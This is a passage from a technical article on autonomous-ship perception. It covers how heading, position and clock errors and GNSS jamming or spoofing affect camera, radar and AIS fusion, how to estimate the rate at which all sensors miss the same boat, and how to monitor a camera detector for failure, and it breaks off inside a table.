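In NavEYE's camera, the mismatch with an AIS position is about 55 pixels. If an AIS ship lies 2 degrees to one side of a boat without AIS, the software may attach the ship's name to the boat. A heading error does not affect distances, so a radar echo and an AIS target that match in range but differ in bearing suggest one, but NavEYE's wide gate between radar and AIS would not reject the pair.

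The heading error also distorts the apparent motion of other vessels. Suppose the ferry from the earlier example is travelling at 18 knots and takes its course and speed from satellites, but rotates its radar measurements by the wrong heading. The stopped fishing boat ahead would appear to drift sideways at 0.6 knots. The software would still predict the closest distance between the two correctly if it calculated it from ranges and bearings relative to the bow, because rotating the whole picture doesn't change the distances in it.

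### False positions, the ship's own and other ships'

If the ship's own position is wrong, camera and radar again agree with each other but not with AIS or the chart. A 65-metre position error shifts everything by 65 metres, which changes the bearing of an object abreast by 2 degrees at one mile but only 0.7 degrees at three. A 2-degree heading error changes bearings by 2 degrees at any distance. With a single object at one mile the two faults can look identical, so the software needs objects at different distances to tell them apart.

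When another ship reports a false position, only comparisons involving that ship's AIS fail. The ship may appear twice, at its radar position and at its AIS position.

| Comparison | Own heading wrong | Own position wrong | Another ship's AIS position wrong | Both ships' positions shifted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera with radar | Intact | Intact | Intact | Intact |
| Camera or radar with AIS | Bearings disagree | Positions disagree | Disagree for that ship | Intact |
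| Camera or radar with chart | Bearings disagree | Positions disagree | Intact | Positions disagree |
| AIS with chart | Intact | Intact | Disagree for that ship | Positions disagree |

In the last column, AIS appears to confirm the radar because the same error has shifted both ships' reported positions, and only the chart can reveal the error. Spoofing, the transmission of false satellite signals, does not usually shift every ship's position by the same amount. A single spoofing transmitter tends to give every receiver that accepts its signal the same false position, so other ships' AIS symbols may appear on top of the ship's own.

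AIS reports can also be false without any satellite fault. The review *Maritime Cybersecurity* (2024) notes that AIS has no message authentication, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can impersonate a vessel. In its guidance for the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping association BIMCO describes attackers placing fake AIS targets near a ship's course line to make it turn or change speed, and tells crews to put visual and radar observations first. Attackers could easily steer an autonomous ship this way if it reacted to any single channel.

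### How a wrong position can hide a boat

An error in the ship's position can make the system lose a boat, rather than just misplace it, if the software uses a land mask to remove detections that fall on land. Suppose a boat is 200 metres off a beach and the ship's position is wrong by 300 metres towards the shore. The software then places the boat 100 metres inland and deletes both the camera detection and the radar echo before they reach the tracker, so the system misses a boat that both sensors detected.

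Position jumps can also break tracks. If the tracker stores objects by latitude and longitude, a jump in the ship's position puts every new radar plot outside the area where the tracker expects it. All the tracks may lapse at once, including those of vessels straight ahead. A tracker that stores positions relative to the ship avoids this. Applying the land mask only after confirming a track would at least keep the boat available for an operator to see.

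### Clocks, mountings, power and networks

Timing faults resemble heading faults when the ship turns. If it turns at one degree per second, a camera image stamped two seconds late is matched with a heading that is wrong by two degrees. A delay in the camera alone can be detected because the camera and radar bearings differ, but the same delay in both goes unnoticed because both sensors then give the same wrong bearing.

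A wrong clock can also misplace AIS targets. An AIS report gives the second at which the vessel fixed its position, and the receiving ship uses its own clock to work out how old that fix is. If that clock were five seconds fast, the software would plot a 12-knot vessel 31 metres too far along its course.

A camera knocked 2 degrees out of line disagrees with radar, AIS and the chart, which still agree with each other. If a mast carrying both the camera and the radar twists, the effect is the same as a heading error. Calibration can hide such faults. Gorad and colleagues used AIS bearings to work out their cameras' mounting angles. If the compass had been 2 degrees wrong at the time, their method would have built that error into the camera's settings, and the error would have become apparent only after somebody corrected the compass.

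Loss of power stops several channels at once, but an alarm can report it immediately. An overloaded network or computer is harder to notice because some data still arrive, as on milliAmpere 2. A frozen process may keep sending its last result, so the software must check the age of the data to avoid treating an old picture of empty sea as a new one.

### Jamming and spoofing of ships

Jamming drowns out satellite signals, so a receiver loses its position. Official bodies have documented a great deal of interference with ships since 2025, but investigators have confirmed it as the cause of very few accidents.

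The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025) describes the best-documented accident after a loss of satellite positioning. In October 2023, the crewed ferry of that name left its planned route after a fault in its navigation equipment, apparently not because of jamming. It struck a shoal in very poor visibility, carried on, and ran hard aground 11 minutes later, spilling heavy fuel oil. The investigators blamed inadequate procedures for navigating safely after losing the GPS signal, and found that the bridge crew had relied on a single method of navigation.

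In the Baltic, Finland and Estonia jointly warned ships about satellite navigation interference in June 2025 and reported it to all IMO members through IMO's *Communication from the Governments of Estonia and Finland* (2025). The Star's *Finland, Estonia issue alert over Gulf of Finland GPS disruptions* (2025) adds that reports of false AIS data had become more frequent. Fintraffic's *Traffic's Vessel Traffic Services prevented eight merchant shipping vessels from potentially running* (2026) reports that Finnish traffic controllers prevented eight possible groundings in 2025. The company says satellite disruption affected the year as a whole, but does not attribute all eight cases to it.

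*Rekordmånga GPS-störningar i Östersjön* (Dagens PS, 2026) reports that a measuring station on Bornholm had already recorded 30 cases of GPS jamming and spoofing that year, compared with 16 in all of 2025. One cargo ship had no usable GPS signal for a whole day between Gdańsk and Gotland. Its autopilot stopped working, so the crew steered by hand with a magnetic compass. Sweden's maritime administration warns that the disturbances also affect AIS and radar, and recommends at least two independent ways of fixing a position.

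The largest figures come from the Gulf. An expert told a UK parliamentary hearing that jamming affected 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz in June 2026, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026). Interference was also heavy in June 2025, when the tankers *Adalynn* and *Front Eagle* collided nearby. Lloyd's List reports that *Front Eagle* had experienced AIS interference. The UAE's energy ministry preliminarily attributed the collision to a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships and did not link it to interference, according to MarineLink's *UAE Cites "Navigational Error" as Crash Cause Near Strait of Hormuz* (2025).

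Spoofing is a more plausible cause of the container ship *MSC Antonia*'s grounding in the Red Sea near Jeddah on 10 May 2025. Ships had reported hours of GPS interference in the area the day before, according to gCaptain. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) reports that the ship's AIS track jumped to a point about 80 km inland. Commercial tracking firms attribute the grounding to interference, but Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* notes that the owner has not confirmed this. The jump is good evidence that the ship's reported position was wrong, but weaker evidence that the crew steered by it, since an 80-kilometre jump is hard to miss. A slow drift would be more dangerous because the position would still look reasonable.

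### Fixing the position by radar and chart

A ship near land can test its satellite position by comparing the coast on its radar with the coast on the chart. Researchers at the Technical University of Denmark automated this in *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection*:

1. In each direction, software takes the nearest radar echo as a possible point on the shoreline.
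2. It tries out a position and heading for the ship, places the points on the chart, and measures the distance D from each to the nearest charted shore.
3. It scores each point roughly as

   score = a × exp(−½(D/σ)²) + b

   where σ is the typical mismatch, a sets the weight of a good match and b allows for random echoes. Because of b, one passing ship cannot ruin the score of an otherwise good position.
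4. It multiplies the scores of all the points and searches for the position and heading with the highest product.
5. Where charted buoys are in range, it matches them to stationary radar targets and refines the result.

In sea trials off Denmark, positions estimated from the shoreline alone differed from the satellite positions with a standard deviation of 61 metres. Refining them with buoys reduced this to 21 metres. The researchers used satellite positions as the truth when calculating these figures and when setting a, b and σ, so preparing the method still depended on satellites.

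Two buoys are also enough to check the heading. Radar gives the direction of the line between them relative to the bow, the chart gives its true direction, and the difference is the ship's heading. The buoys need to be well separated, because even when they are 1,000 metres apart, a 35-metre error across the line produces a 2-degree error in heading.

The researchers' software detects spoofing by monitoring the gap between the satellite and shoreline positions. This gap varies with the shape of the coast and the accuracy of the chart, so a fixed limit would cause false alarms. The software instead compares the gaps in two stretches of data, 9 and 18 minutes long, and raises an alarm if their distributions differ too much. It runs two versions of this test, one that assumes a bell-shaped distribution and one that estimates the shape from the data.

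The researchers added a false sideways drift of 20 metres a minute to recorded satellite positions. In the example they describe in detail, the more flexible test raised the alarm after 5.8 minutes, when the position was wrong by 116 metres, and the bell-curve test after 9 minutes, when it was wrong by 180 metres. A slower drift could take much longer to detect because the software adapts to gradual changes. The alarm threshold is meant to give one false alarm a year, a rate that a few sea trials cannot confirm.

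A jammed receiver that keeps repeating its last position is easier to catch. At 18 knots, the gap grows by 556 metres a minute.

### Visual bearings, inertial sensors and depth

Cameras can provide a fix from lighthouses, towers and other charted landmarks. Each true bearing places the ship on a line through the landmark, and two lines cross at its position. Gorad and colleagues measured a typical error of 0.43 degrees, which would shift a line by about 28 metres for a landmark two miles away. A wrong heading rotates every line but does not change the angles between landmarks, so three suitably placed landmarks are enough to calculate both position and heading.

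Inertial sensors need no outside signal. They measure acceleration and rotation, and software uses these measurements to calculate how far the ship has moved. A constant acceleration error b produces a position error of about ½bt² after time t. If b were, for example, 0.001 metres per second squared, the position error would be 1.8 metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten. Inertial sensors can therefore expose a sudden jump in the reported position, but the Danish researchers' simulated drift would reach only 200 metres in ten minutes, about the same as the sensor's own error.

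Admiralty (2025), the UK Hydrographic Office's publishing arm, also tells crews to compare the satellite position with one calculated from heading and speed, and the measured depth with the charted depth. A 2-degree heading error would put the calculated position 65 metres off for every nautical mile travelled. Measured depth depends on neither satellites nor radar, but it is a poor guide to position over a flat seabed.

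### What the channels still share

These checks shift some of the dependence to the radar, charts and camera. If the ship fixes its position by radar, a misaligned or rain-cluttered radar can corrupt both the ship's position and its tracks of nearby boats. Chart errors affect both the shoreline match and the charted buoys that the camera looks for. If the camera supplies the landmark bearings, a dirty lens can weaken both the position check and the lookout.

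The power supply, network, clock and computer remain shared unless the builder separates them. In *The navigation problem sensor fusion has to solve*, Dagdilelis, one of the Danish researchers, proposes systematically analysing these dependencies to find where a ship has real redundancy. The analysis would need to trace each measurement back to a source that the other channel does not use.

None of the position checks corrects the positions that other ships broadcast, so radar or cameras must still verify those. Radar positioning needs land or charted marks within range. Far offshore, a ship whose satellite receiver has failed may have only its inertial sensors, compass and speed log, and its position error will grow until it can observe the sky or a coast.

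## Estimating how often every sensor misses the same object

Bad weather, AIS-based training labels and faulty own-ship data can all make the camera and radar miss the same boat. To judge how well radar backs up the camera detector, engineers need to know how often this happens. The joint miss rate is the share of encounters in which every channel the ship relies on fails to report the same object in time.

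### Counting encounters instead of images

Each trial should be one encounter with one object, and the deadline should be the last moment the ship can safely avoid it. Suppose the ferry from the earlier example must start turning 0.6 nautical miles from the fishing boat (an invented figure), a distance it covers in two minutes at 18 knots. A radar track first confirmed at half a mile then counts as a miss, while one first confirmed at one mile counts as a success, even if most earlier antenna turns produced no echo.

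*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) uses a similar unit, called a demand, for a nuclear reactor's protection system. A demand covers the whole course of a dangerous event, including how the sensor readings change over time. The system either handles the demand or fails.

AIS never detects a boat without a transponder, so the joint miss rate for such boats depends only on the camera and radar. Engineers should also keep a separate count of boats that a sensor reported but the arbitration rules discarded, because these endanger the ship just as much but require a different remedy.

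Counting images instead of encounters would make a test look much larger than it is. At five images a second, the ferry's ten-minute approach produces 3,000 images of the same boat in the same light. Successive misses often share a cause, such as fog. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about low sun and gusts of rain affecting a car's sensors.

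Suppose, as an invented example, that a detector misses a boat in 10% of images. If the misses were independent, it would miss the boat in five given consecutive images once in 100,000 times. If each miss makes the next one 90% likely, the probability of missing it in all five is 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 6.6%.

Encounters can also depend on each other, because a ship may meet twenty boats in the same fog bank. Berk and colleagues treat weather as a slower change in the error rate and divide test time among weather conditions in proportion to how common each one is. A joint miss rate measured mainly on calm summer days would apply only to those conditions.

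### Two ways to write the joint miss rate

Let A mean that the camera misses the object and B that radar misses it. The joint miss rate is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

where P(B given A) is the share of the camera's misses that radar misses as well. The same quantity can also be written as

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), corrects for dependence between the misses. It is zero if they are independent, positive if the sensors tend to miss the same objects, and negative if each tends to detect what the other misses.

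Researchers often convert the covariance to a correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent misses and 1 for two sensors that always miss together. If both sensors have the same miss rate p, then

P(A and B) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Berk and colleagues point out that ρ is close to P(B given A) when p is small and ρ is much larger than p. The table applies the formula to two sensors that each miss 1% of objects.

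| Correlation between misses | Joint misses per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 31 |

A correlation of 0.01 would look negligible in most experiments, but here it doubles the joint miss rate.

### How a few hard encounters cause most joint misses

In this invented example, 90% of encounters are easy, and the camera and radar each miss 1% of the objects. The other 10% are hard, and each sensor misses 41% of the objects. Within each group, the two sensors' misses are independent of each other. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 encounters.

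| | Encounters | Camera misses | Radar misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9,000 | 90 | 90 | 0.9 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 410 | 410 | 168.1 |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 500 | 169 |

Each sensor misses 5% of encounters overall, so an engineer who assumed independence would multiply 5% by 5% and expect both to miss in 0.25% of encounters, or 25 in 10,000. The actual rate is 1.69%, nearly seven times as high. Neither sensor affects the other, but a camera miss means the encounter is probably hard, which raises the chance of a radar miss from 5% to 34%. The covariance between the misses is 0.0144 and the correlation is about 0.3.

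The average miss rates alone cannot reveal this. The next table keeps both averages at 5% and changes only how the misses are distributed.

| How the misses are distributed | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| The same 10% of encounters are hard for both sensors | 1.69% |
| The camera has easy and hard encounters, but radar misses 5% in both | 0.25% |
| 10% of encounters are hard for the camera and a different 10% for radar | 0.09% |

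Fog in calm water, which hardly affects radar, resembles the last row, while heavy rain and rough seas are closer to the first.

Software engineers studied the same problem when they wrote several versions of a program in the hope that the versions would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee proposed in 1985 that some inputs are harder than others for every version. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software* defines their difficulty function, θ(x), as the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on demand x. If two programs are developed independently, the expected probability that both fail is

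average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is never negative, so two such programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. In the example above, the camera and radar have the same difficulty function, and its variance is the 0.0144 found earlier.

Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the model by giving different development methods different difficulty functions. The covariance between the two functions then replaces the variance, and it can be negative. A camera and a radar rely on different physics, so this version suits them better. It also covers the middle row of the table, because if one channel is equally reliable in all conditions, the two fail independently however much the other's reliability varies.

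Sorting encounters by weather is not enough if something else, such as vessel size, also affects both sensors. Suppose half the hard encounters involve large vessels, which each sensor misses 2% of the time, and half involve small boats, which each misses 80% of the time. Each sensor still misses 41% of objects in hard encounters and 5% overall, but the joint miss rate rises from 1.69% to 3.2%. An engineer who recorded the weather but not vessel size would underestimate the joint miss rate by almost half.

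### A limit when only radar's weak conditions are known

Radar engineers can estimate miss rates for different sea states and target sizes, but it is harder to predict the conditions in which a neural network will perform poorly. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004) faced a similar problem in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*, with a nuclear reactor that had two protection channels. They could estimate hardware failures for each type of demand, of which there were fewer than 20, but they had only an average failure rate for the software in one channel.

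Their solution assumes the worst distribution of the software's failures:

1. Find the type of demand on which the other channel fails most often.
2. Assign as many of the software's failures as possible to that type.
3. If any failures remain, assign them to the next-worst type, and continue until none are left.

For the ship, the camera detector takes the place of the software. Suppose engineers know that radar misses 1% of objects in easy encounters and 41% in hard ones, but know only the camera's average miss rate, 5%. In the worst case, all the camera's misses fall in hard encounters, so the joint miss rate is at most 5% × 41%, or 2.05%. This bound is above the true 1.69% in the example, but engineers can calculate it without knowing when the camera fails.

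The limit holds only if the categories are fine enough that the two channels fail independently within each one. Bishop and colleagues assume this and warn that their result is too optimistic if it is false. If hard encounters include the small boats that radar misses 80% of the time, the limit rises to 4%. The camera's average miss rate must also apply to the ship's actual encounters, so testing the detector mainly on large vessels would make the limit too low.

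### The beta factor

IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, allows for shared failures with a beta factor, β. This is the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a common cause and affect the other channel as well. If two channels each fail with probability p, the chance that both fail is approximately

βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term covers shared failures and the second covers separate failures that coincide. With p at 5% and β at 2% (an invented value), the joint miss rate is 0.34%, a fifth of the rate in the two-condition example. Matching that example would take a β of about 31%.

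The beta factor is most useful for hardware breakdowns, such as a flood that disables two control units. Missed boats are different because both sensors may be working as designed. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes this distinction for cars, noting that technical measures can often prevent a hardware or software fault from affecting two components, but that using different kinds of sensor only reduces the factors that limit the performance of both.

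β also depends on the ship's operating conditions, which a single value doesn't show. In the example, misses are independent within the easy encounters and within the hard ones, so β is zero in each group. The 31% comes entirely from mixing the two groups. If only 1% of encounters were hard, β would be about 12%, so a value measured on one route may be wrong for another.

### Estimating the objects that neither sensor reported

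A ship's log cannot list the boats that every sensor missed, but capture-recapture can estimate their number. With two sensors, it uses how many boats each reported alone and how many both reported. According to Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, Petersen devised the method in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord, in Denmark. It works for any search by two or more people or devices.

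Suppose camera and radar both report 900 objects, the camera alone reports 50, and radar alone reports 40. Radar reported 940 objects in total, and the camera found 900 of them, or 95.7%. If the camera is equally good at finding objects that radar misses, the 50 it found alone are 95.7% of those too, which leaves about 2 that neither reported. In general,

number missed by both ≈ (camera only × radar only) / both = 50 × 40 / 900 ≈ 2.2

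This suggests a joint miss rate of about 0.2%, but the estimate depends on the sensors missing objects independently, which is what the engineer wants to test. If the sensors tend to miss the same objects, the camera will find a smaller share of those that radar missed, so the estimate will be too low.

In 10,000 encounters from the two-condition example, both sensors report 9,169 objects, each reports 331 that the other misses, and both miss 169. The formula would estimate that both miss only 12. Applying it separately to easy and hard encounters gives the correct 169, because the misses are independent within each group. But if the hard encounters also contain the mixture of large vessels and small boats described above, both sensors miss 321 objects, and the separate estimates add up to only 17.

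*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which uses capture-recapture to estimate deaths in Gaza, describes two common difficulties: imperfect linking of records between lists, and capture probabilities that vary from person to person. On a ship, the association step links the records. If the software fails to match 10 of the 900 pairs, it records 10 extra camera-only objects and 10 extra radar-only ones, and the estimate rises from 2.2 to 3.4. If it wrongly matches 10 camera-only objects with 10 radar-only ones, the estimate falls to 1.3.

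False alarms increase the estimate because the formula counts a wave crest marked by the camera as an object that radar missed. If the camera also marked 50 wave crests, the estimate would double. People therefore need to check reports that come from only one sensor, rather than assume they are false.

Reviewers should also check some periods when neither sensor reported anything. *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (2026), an audit of rooftop solar panels, compares detections in aerial or satellite images with an official register. It treats undetected panels as misses to be estimated and describes the usual correction, which is to label a sample from each category and measure the detector's errors on it. For a ship, reviewers could search randomly chosen thermal recordings and raw radar echoes for boats missing from the log, though they would still miss any boat that left no trace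 in either.

### Adding a third channel

A third channel can directly reveal some of the objects that the other two both missed. In this invented breakdown, AIS reports some of the vessels from the capture-recapture example.

| | Camera and radar | Camera only | Radar only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vessels reported by AIS | 500 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Objects not reported by AIS | 400 | 30 | 20 | unknown |

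Among vessels with AIS, the independence formula predicts 20 × 20 / 500, or 0.8, joint misses. The actual number is 4, five times as many. If the same factor applies to objects without AIS, they account for 5 × 30 × 20 / 400, or 7.5, joint misses. The total is then 11.5, compared with the original estimate of 2.2.

The factor of five may be too low for boats without AIS, because they tend to be smaller. A shore radar or drone camera would make a better third channel if it can detect small boats from another angle. The third channel should share as few weaknesses as possible with the sensors under test.

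### Using a boat with a known position

Engineers can count joint misses directly by using a test boat that carries a GPS logger. They can also choose a small wooden boat and wait for rough weather, rather than rely on meeting enough such boats during normal voyages.

Suppose 100 independent runs in the example's hard conditions produce 17 joint misses. The 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate in those conditions is about 10 to 26%. If 10% of the ship's encounters are hard, they add about 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points to the overall joint miss rate. In ordinary traffic, the ship would need about 1,000 encounters to get 100 hard ones.

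This calculation needs a separate estimate of how common hard encounters are. *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar approach for cars. Engineers use a test track to measure how rain, temperature and light affect the sensors, then combine the results with how often each condition occurs. This takes less testing than ordinary driving, but the engineers must already know which conditions matter, and the method can account for only some of their combined effects.

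A hundred runs with one boat on one afternoon would mostly measure how well the sensors detect that hull in that afternoon's waves, so they would not be 100 independent trials. The test should use several kinds of boat on different days, and the software should receive no information from the GPS logger.

### How many encounters a test needs

If the true joint miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no joint misses in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that a test without joint misses leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

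p ≈ 3/n

Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 encounters without a joint miss. It takes about 47,000 if the test plan allows one joint miss and about 63,000 if it allows two. Berk and colleagues warn that engineers must fix the length of the test in advance, because the result is biased if they can extend the test whenever a miss occurs.

A ship with ten suitable encounters a day would need more than eight years to record 30,000 encounters. A fleet of 20 such ships would need five months, though its encounters might share the same weather and traffic. Counting images instead of encounters would make the task look easy, because ten approaches of ten minutes each would produce 30,000 images.

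A system must also be much better than the target to be likely to pass the test. A system with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a joint miss. For a 90% chance, its rate would have to be about 1 in 285,000.

Bayesian methods can reduce the number of encounters needed. Berk and colleagues start from a standard prior, a description of beliefs about the error rate before the test, that gives extra weight to very low rates. With that prior, about 19,000 encounters without a joint miss would be enough. The reduction of nearly 11,000 comes from the prior, not from additional evidence. Another prior they discuss, which treats all rates as equally plausible, gives 30,000 again.

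If the sensors' misses are independent, testing each sensor separately takes far fewer encounters than testing them together. Two sensors that each miss no more than 1 object in 100 would then both miss the same object no more than 1 time in 10,000. About 370 encounters without a miss would be enough to support the 1-in-100 limit for each sensor, based on a formula in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021). That number includes an allowance for making two claims at once.

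Independence is hard to prove. To keep the joint miss rate p near 1 in 10,000, the correlation between the sensors' misses must be no more than about 0.01. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. With the lowest of their confidence factors, it takes about 2.7/p, or 27,000 encounters. Even that may be too few, because independent sensors would produce fewer than three joint misses on average in that many encounters, and the formula's approximation is unreliable with so few misses.

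Concentrating tests on hard conditions can reduce the number of encounters needed. If hard conditions make up 10% of encounters and cause nearly all joint misses, an overall rate of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to about 1 in 1,000 in hard conditions, which takes about 3,000 test runs to show. But engineers would need other evidence that joint misses in easy conditions are negligible, since testing that directly would again take tens of thousands of encounters.

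### What studies of road vehicles have found

Berk and colleagues use invented error rates to show how much dependence between sensor errors can affect the amount of testing needed. In their example, three identical car sensors vote, and the system makes an error if at least two of them are wrong in the same measurement. The target is no more than one system error in 10 million hours. Testing each sensor takes 40 hours of error-free driving if the sensors' errors are independent, but 19.2 million hours if the errors always occur together.

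The 40-hour figure would not apply to ships. Each measurement in the calculation lasts a twentieth of a second, so two brief, independent errors almost never coincide. A small boat in heavy rain can stay hidden from a ship's sensors for minutes, which gives two separate misses much more time to overlap.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured dependence between real neural networks, but on simple image-recognition tasks instead of traffic. The errors of two networks trained on the same images of handwritten letters had a correlation of 0.71. Training them on separate sets of images reduced this to 0.58, while changing the design of one network made almost no difference. This suggests that adding a second camera detector with a different design but the same training images would give little protection.

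The researchers imitated different sensors by showing five networks the same three-dimensional digit from different angles. The average correlation fell to about 0.24, but all five networks were still wrong together on about 3% of the digits. If their errors had been independent, their individual accuracies would imply about 0.1%. Camera and radar differ much more than two views of a digit, so their correlation could be lower, but it could be higher in bad weather, which the experiment did not include.

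Networks can also be trained to make different mistakes, but this can make them less accurate. In one experiment with five networks, training them strongly to differ reduced the average correlation from 0.70 to 0.43, but the accuracy of one network fell from 92% to 39%. A network that fails this often is a poor backup, even if it fails on different images from the others.

Other researchers have tried to estimate sensor reliability from ordinary driving, without an independent record of which objects were present. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* (Kryda, Berk and colleagues, 2021) reports estimates that matched the reliabilities measured against such a record only in order of magnitude. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) reports estimates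 close to the true values, using data from the self-driving car company Waymo, but changing the method's settings could change the results.

This is difficult partly because the sensors' reports provide too few numbers to solve for all the unknowns. For each patch of road, two sensors can both report an object, both report nothing, or disagree in either direction. The shares of these four results add up to 100%, so only three of them are independent. But there are five unknowns: how often an object is present, and each sensor's detection and false-alarm probabilities. Three sensors provide seven independent shares for seven unknowns, which leaves none for estimating the dependence between sensors. Berk and colleagues therefore say that such methods give correct results only if they model this dependence adequately. They expect cameras, radar and lidar to be only weakly dependent, but leave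 measuring this to future research.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives an example in which radar and lidar may fail together because the software for both can struggle to separate a stationary object from the background. A Doppler radar may similarly lose a stopped fishing boat among the waves. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), it is reasonable to assume that sensors fail independently in some isolated conditions, such as when sunlight blinds a camera but not a radar, but software delays or calibration faults can make that assumption wrong. Neither paper gives a measured joint miss rate for its example.

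### What ship studies can contribute

The ship experiments described earlier give only partial information about the joint miss rate. NavEYE's matching score excludes joint misses, and SINTEF and Kongsberg had no independent record from which to count them.

Hand-checked images from Holst and colleagues give a rough estimate of how often the camera detector and AIS both miss a vessel. Of 581 vessels, 2 (about 0.3%) had neither a detection box nor usable AIS data. The detector missed at least 5 vessels, and at least 141 had no usable AIS data, so if the misses were independent, we would expect slightly more than 1 vessel to be missed by both. The difference between 1 and 2 could easily be chance. The checkers could count only boats visible in the images, and they counted vessels per image rather than per encounter.

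Measuring directly how often camera and radar miss the same object requires both sensors and boats carrying GPS loggers. Helgesen and colleagues had these, but they used only two boats, at short range from land. Even if a similar trial had 12 independent runs (an invented number) and no joint misses, the true joint miss rate could still be as high as 22%.

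## Using disagreement between sensors to notice that the camera detector is failing

A joint miss rate measured before a voyage applies to a healthy camera detector. During the voyage, salt may build up on the lens, a software update may go wrong, or the ship may enter waters unlike those in the training images. A consistency check looks for such changes by testing whether the channels agree as often as they should. Arbitration has to resolve the disagreement when a single radar track has no matching camera box, but many such tracks may mean that the detector itself is failing.

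### Predicting what the camera should see

A monitor for missed vessels could work in six steps:

1. It checks the ship's position, heading and clock, because errors in these would put its predictions in the wrong part of the image.
2. It collects objects from radar tracks, AIS reports and the chart, and calculates where each should appear in the image and how many pixels it should cover.
3. It removes objects that are outside the camera's view, behind a headland or another vessel, or too small for the detector to find reliably.
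4. It looks up how often a healthy detector misses objects of each size and distance in the current light and weather.
5. It records whether the detector marks each remaining object within a short period, such as ten seconds.
6. It compares the number of misses with the number expected, and raises an alarm if chance is unlikely to explain the excess.

If a healthy detector misses 5% of nearby ships and 25% of distant ones (invented figures), it should miss on average 6 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.3 ships out of six nearby and four distant ones.

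When another sensor detects an object that the camera does not, this should count as a camera miss only if the camera could have seen the object. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch, 2020) applies this rule to simulated roadside sensors. The software counts a miss only if the object is in the sensor's unobstructed field of view, then divides the number of misses by the total number of misses and observations.

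The normal miss rates should come from voyages on which engineers knew the detector was healthy. If the monitor keeps updating them from recent data, a slowly thickening film of salt will raise the normal rates and go unnoticed. The ship also needs a fixed limit on the miss rate. If a healthy detector misses 60% of vessels in thick haze, that rate is normal for the conditions, but the ship still can't rely on its cameras.

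### Testing for too many misses

Suppose, as an invented example, that the monitor expects the camera to see ten vessels, and a healthy detector misses each with a probability of 10%. If the misses are independent, the chance of k or more is

P(k or more) = Σ C(10, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ⁱ, for i from k to 10

where C(10, i) is the number of ways to choose i vessels from ten. Four or more misses have a probability of 1.3%. The table compares three alarm limits, using a detector that misses half of all vessels as the faulty one.

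| Alarm at | Healthy detector raises alarm | Faulty detector raises alarm | Time between false alarms, one test an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more misses | 7.0% | 95% | 14 hours |
| 4 or more misses | 1.3% | 83% | 3 days |
| 5 or more misses | 0.16% | 62% | 25 days |

If the detector is faulty during one test in a hundred, only about 40% of alarms at the four-miss limit will be genuine, so a probability of 1.3% does not mean that the detector is 98.7% likely to be faulty. Raising the limit to five misses makes 79% of alarms genuine, but more faults go undetected.

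Counting images instead of vessels would make the test unreliable, because images of the same vessel are not independent. At five images a second, ten seconds of video gives 50 chances to detect each vessel, or 500 for ten vessels. If spray hides two of the vessels throughout, the detector misses 100 times, when the expected number is 50. If every image were independent, the probability of so many misses would be less than one in ten billion. But if each vessel is either visible throughout or hidden throughout, the relevant probability is that of missing two or more vessels out of ten, which is 26%.

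The detector can also miss different vessels for the same reason. Suppose it misses 5% of vessels 90% of the time, and 55% the other 10% of the time, when the sun is low. The average miss rate is still 10%, but four or more misses now occur in 9% of tests. Using a separate normal rate for low sun would prevent most of these alarms, but the fixed limit on the miss rate should still trigger a warning that the cameras are unreliable then.

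Geissler and colleagues reduce the dependence between successive measurements by averaging over five-second intervals, which they found long enough for simulated traffic to change significantly. They diagnose a fault when the 95% confidence range of an interval's average no longer overlaps the fault-free range. Ships pass each other much more slowly, so five seconds would be far too short at sea, and it is safer to count each vessel once per encounter.

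### Delay and false alarms

A sequential test updates a running score after each vessel instead of waiting for ten. In this simple version, each miss adds 3 points and each detection subtracts 1, but the score never falls below zero. A miss is five times as likely from the faulty detector as from the healthy one, and a detection is 0.56 times as likely. The points are roughly proportional to the natural logarithms of these ratios, 1.61 and −0.59, which measure the strength of the evidence.

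The table gives the average number of vessels before an alarm, calculated for independent misses.

| Alarm at | Healthy, misses 10% | Faulty, misses 50% |
|---|---|---|
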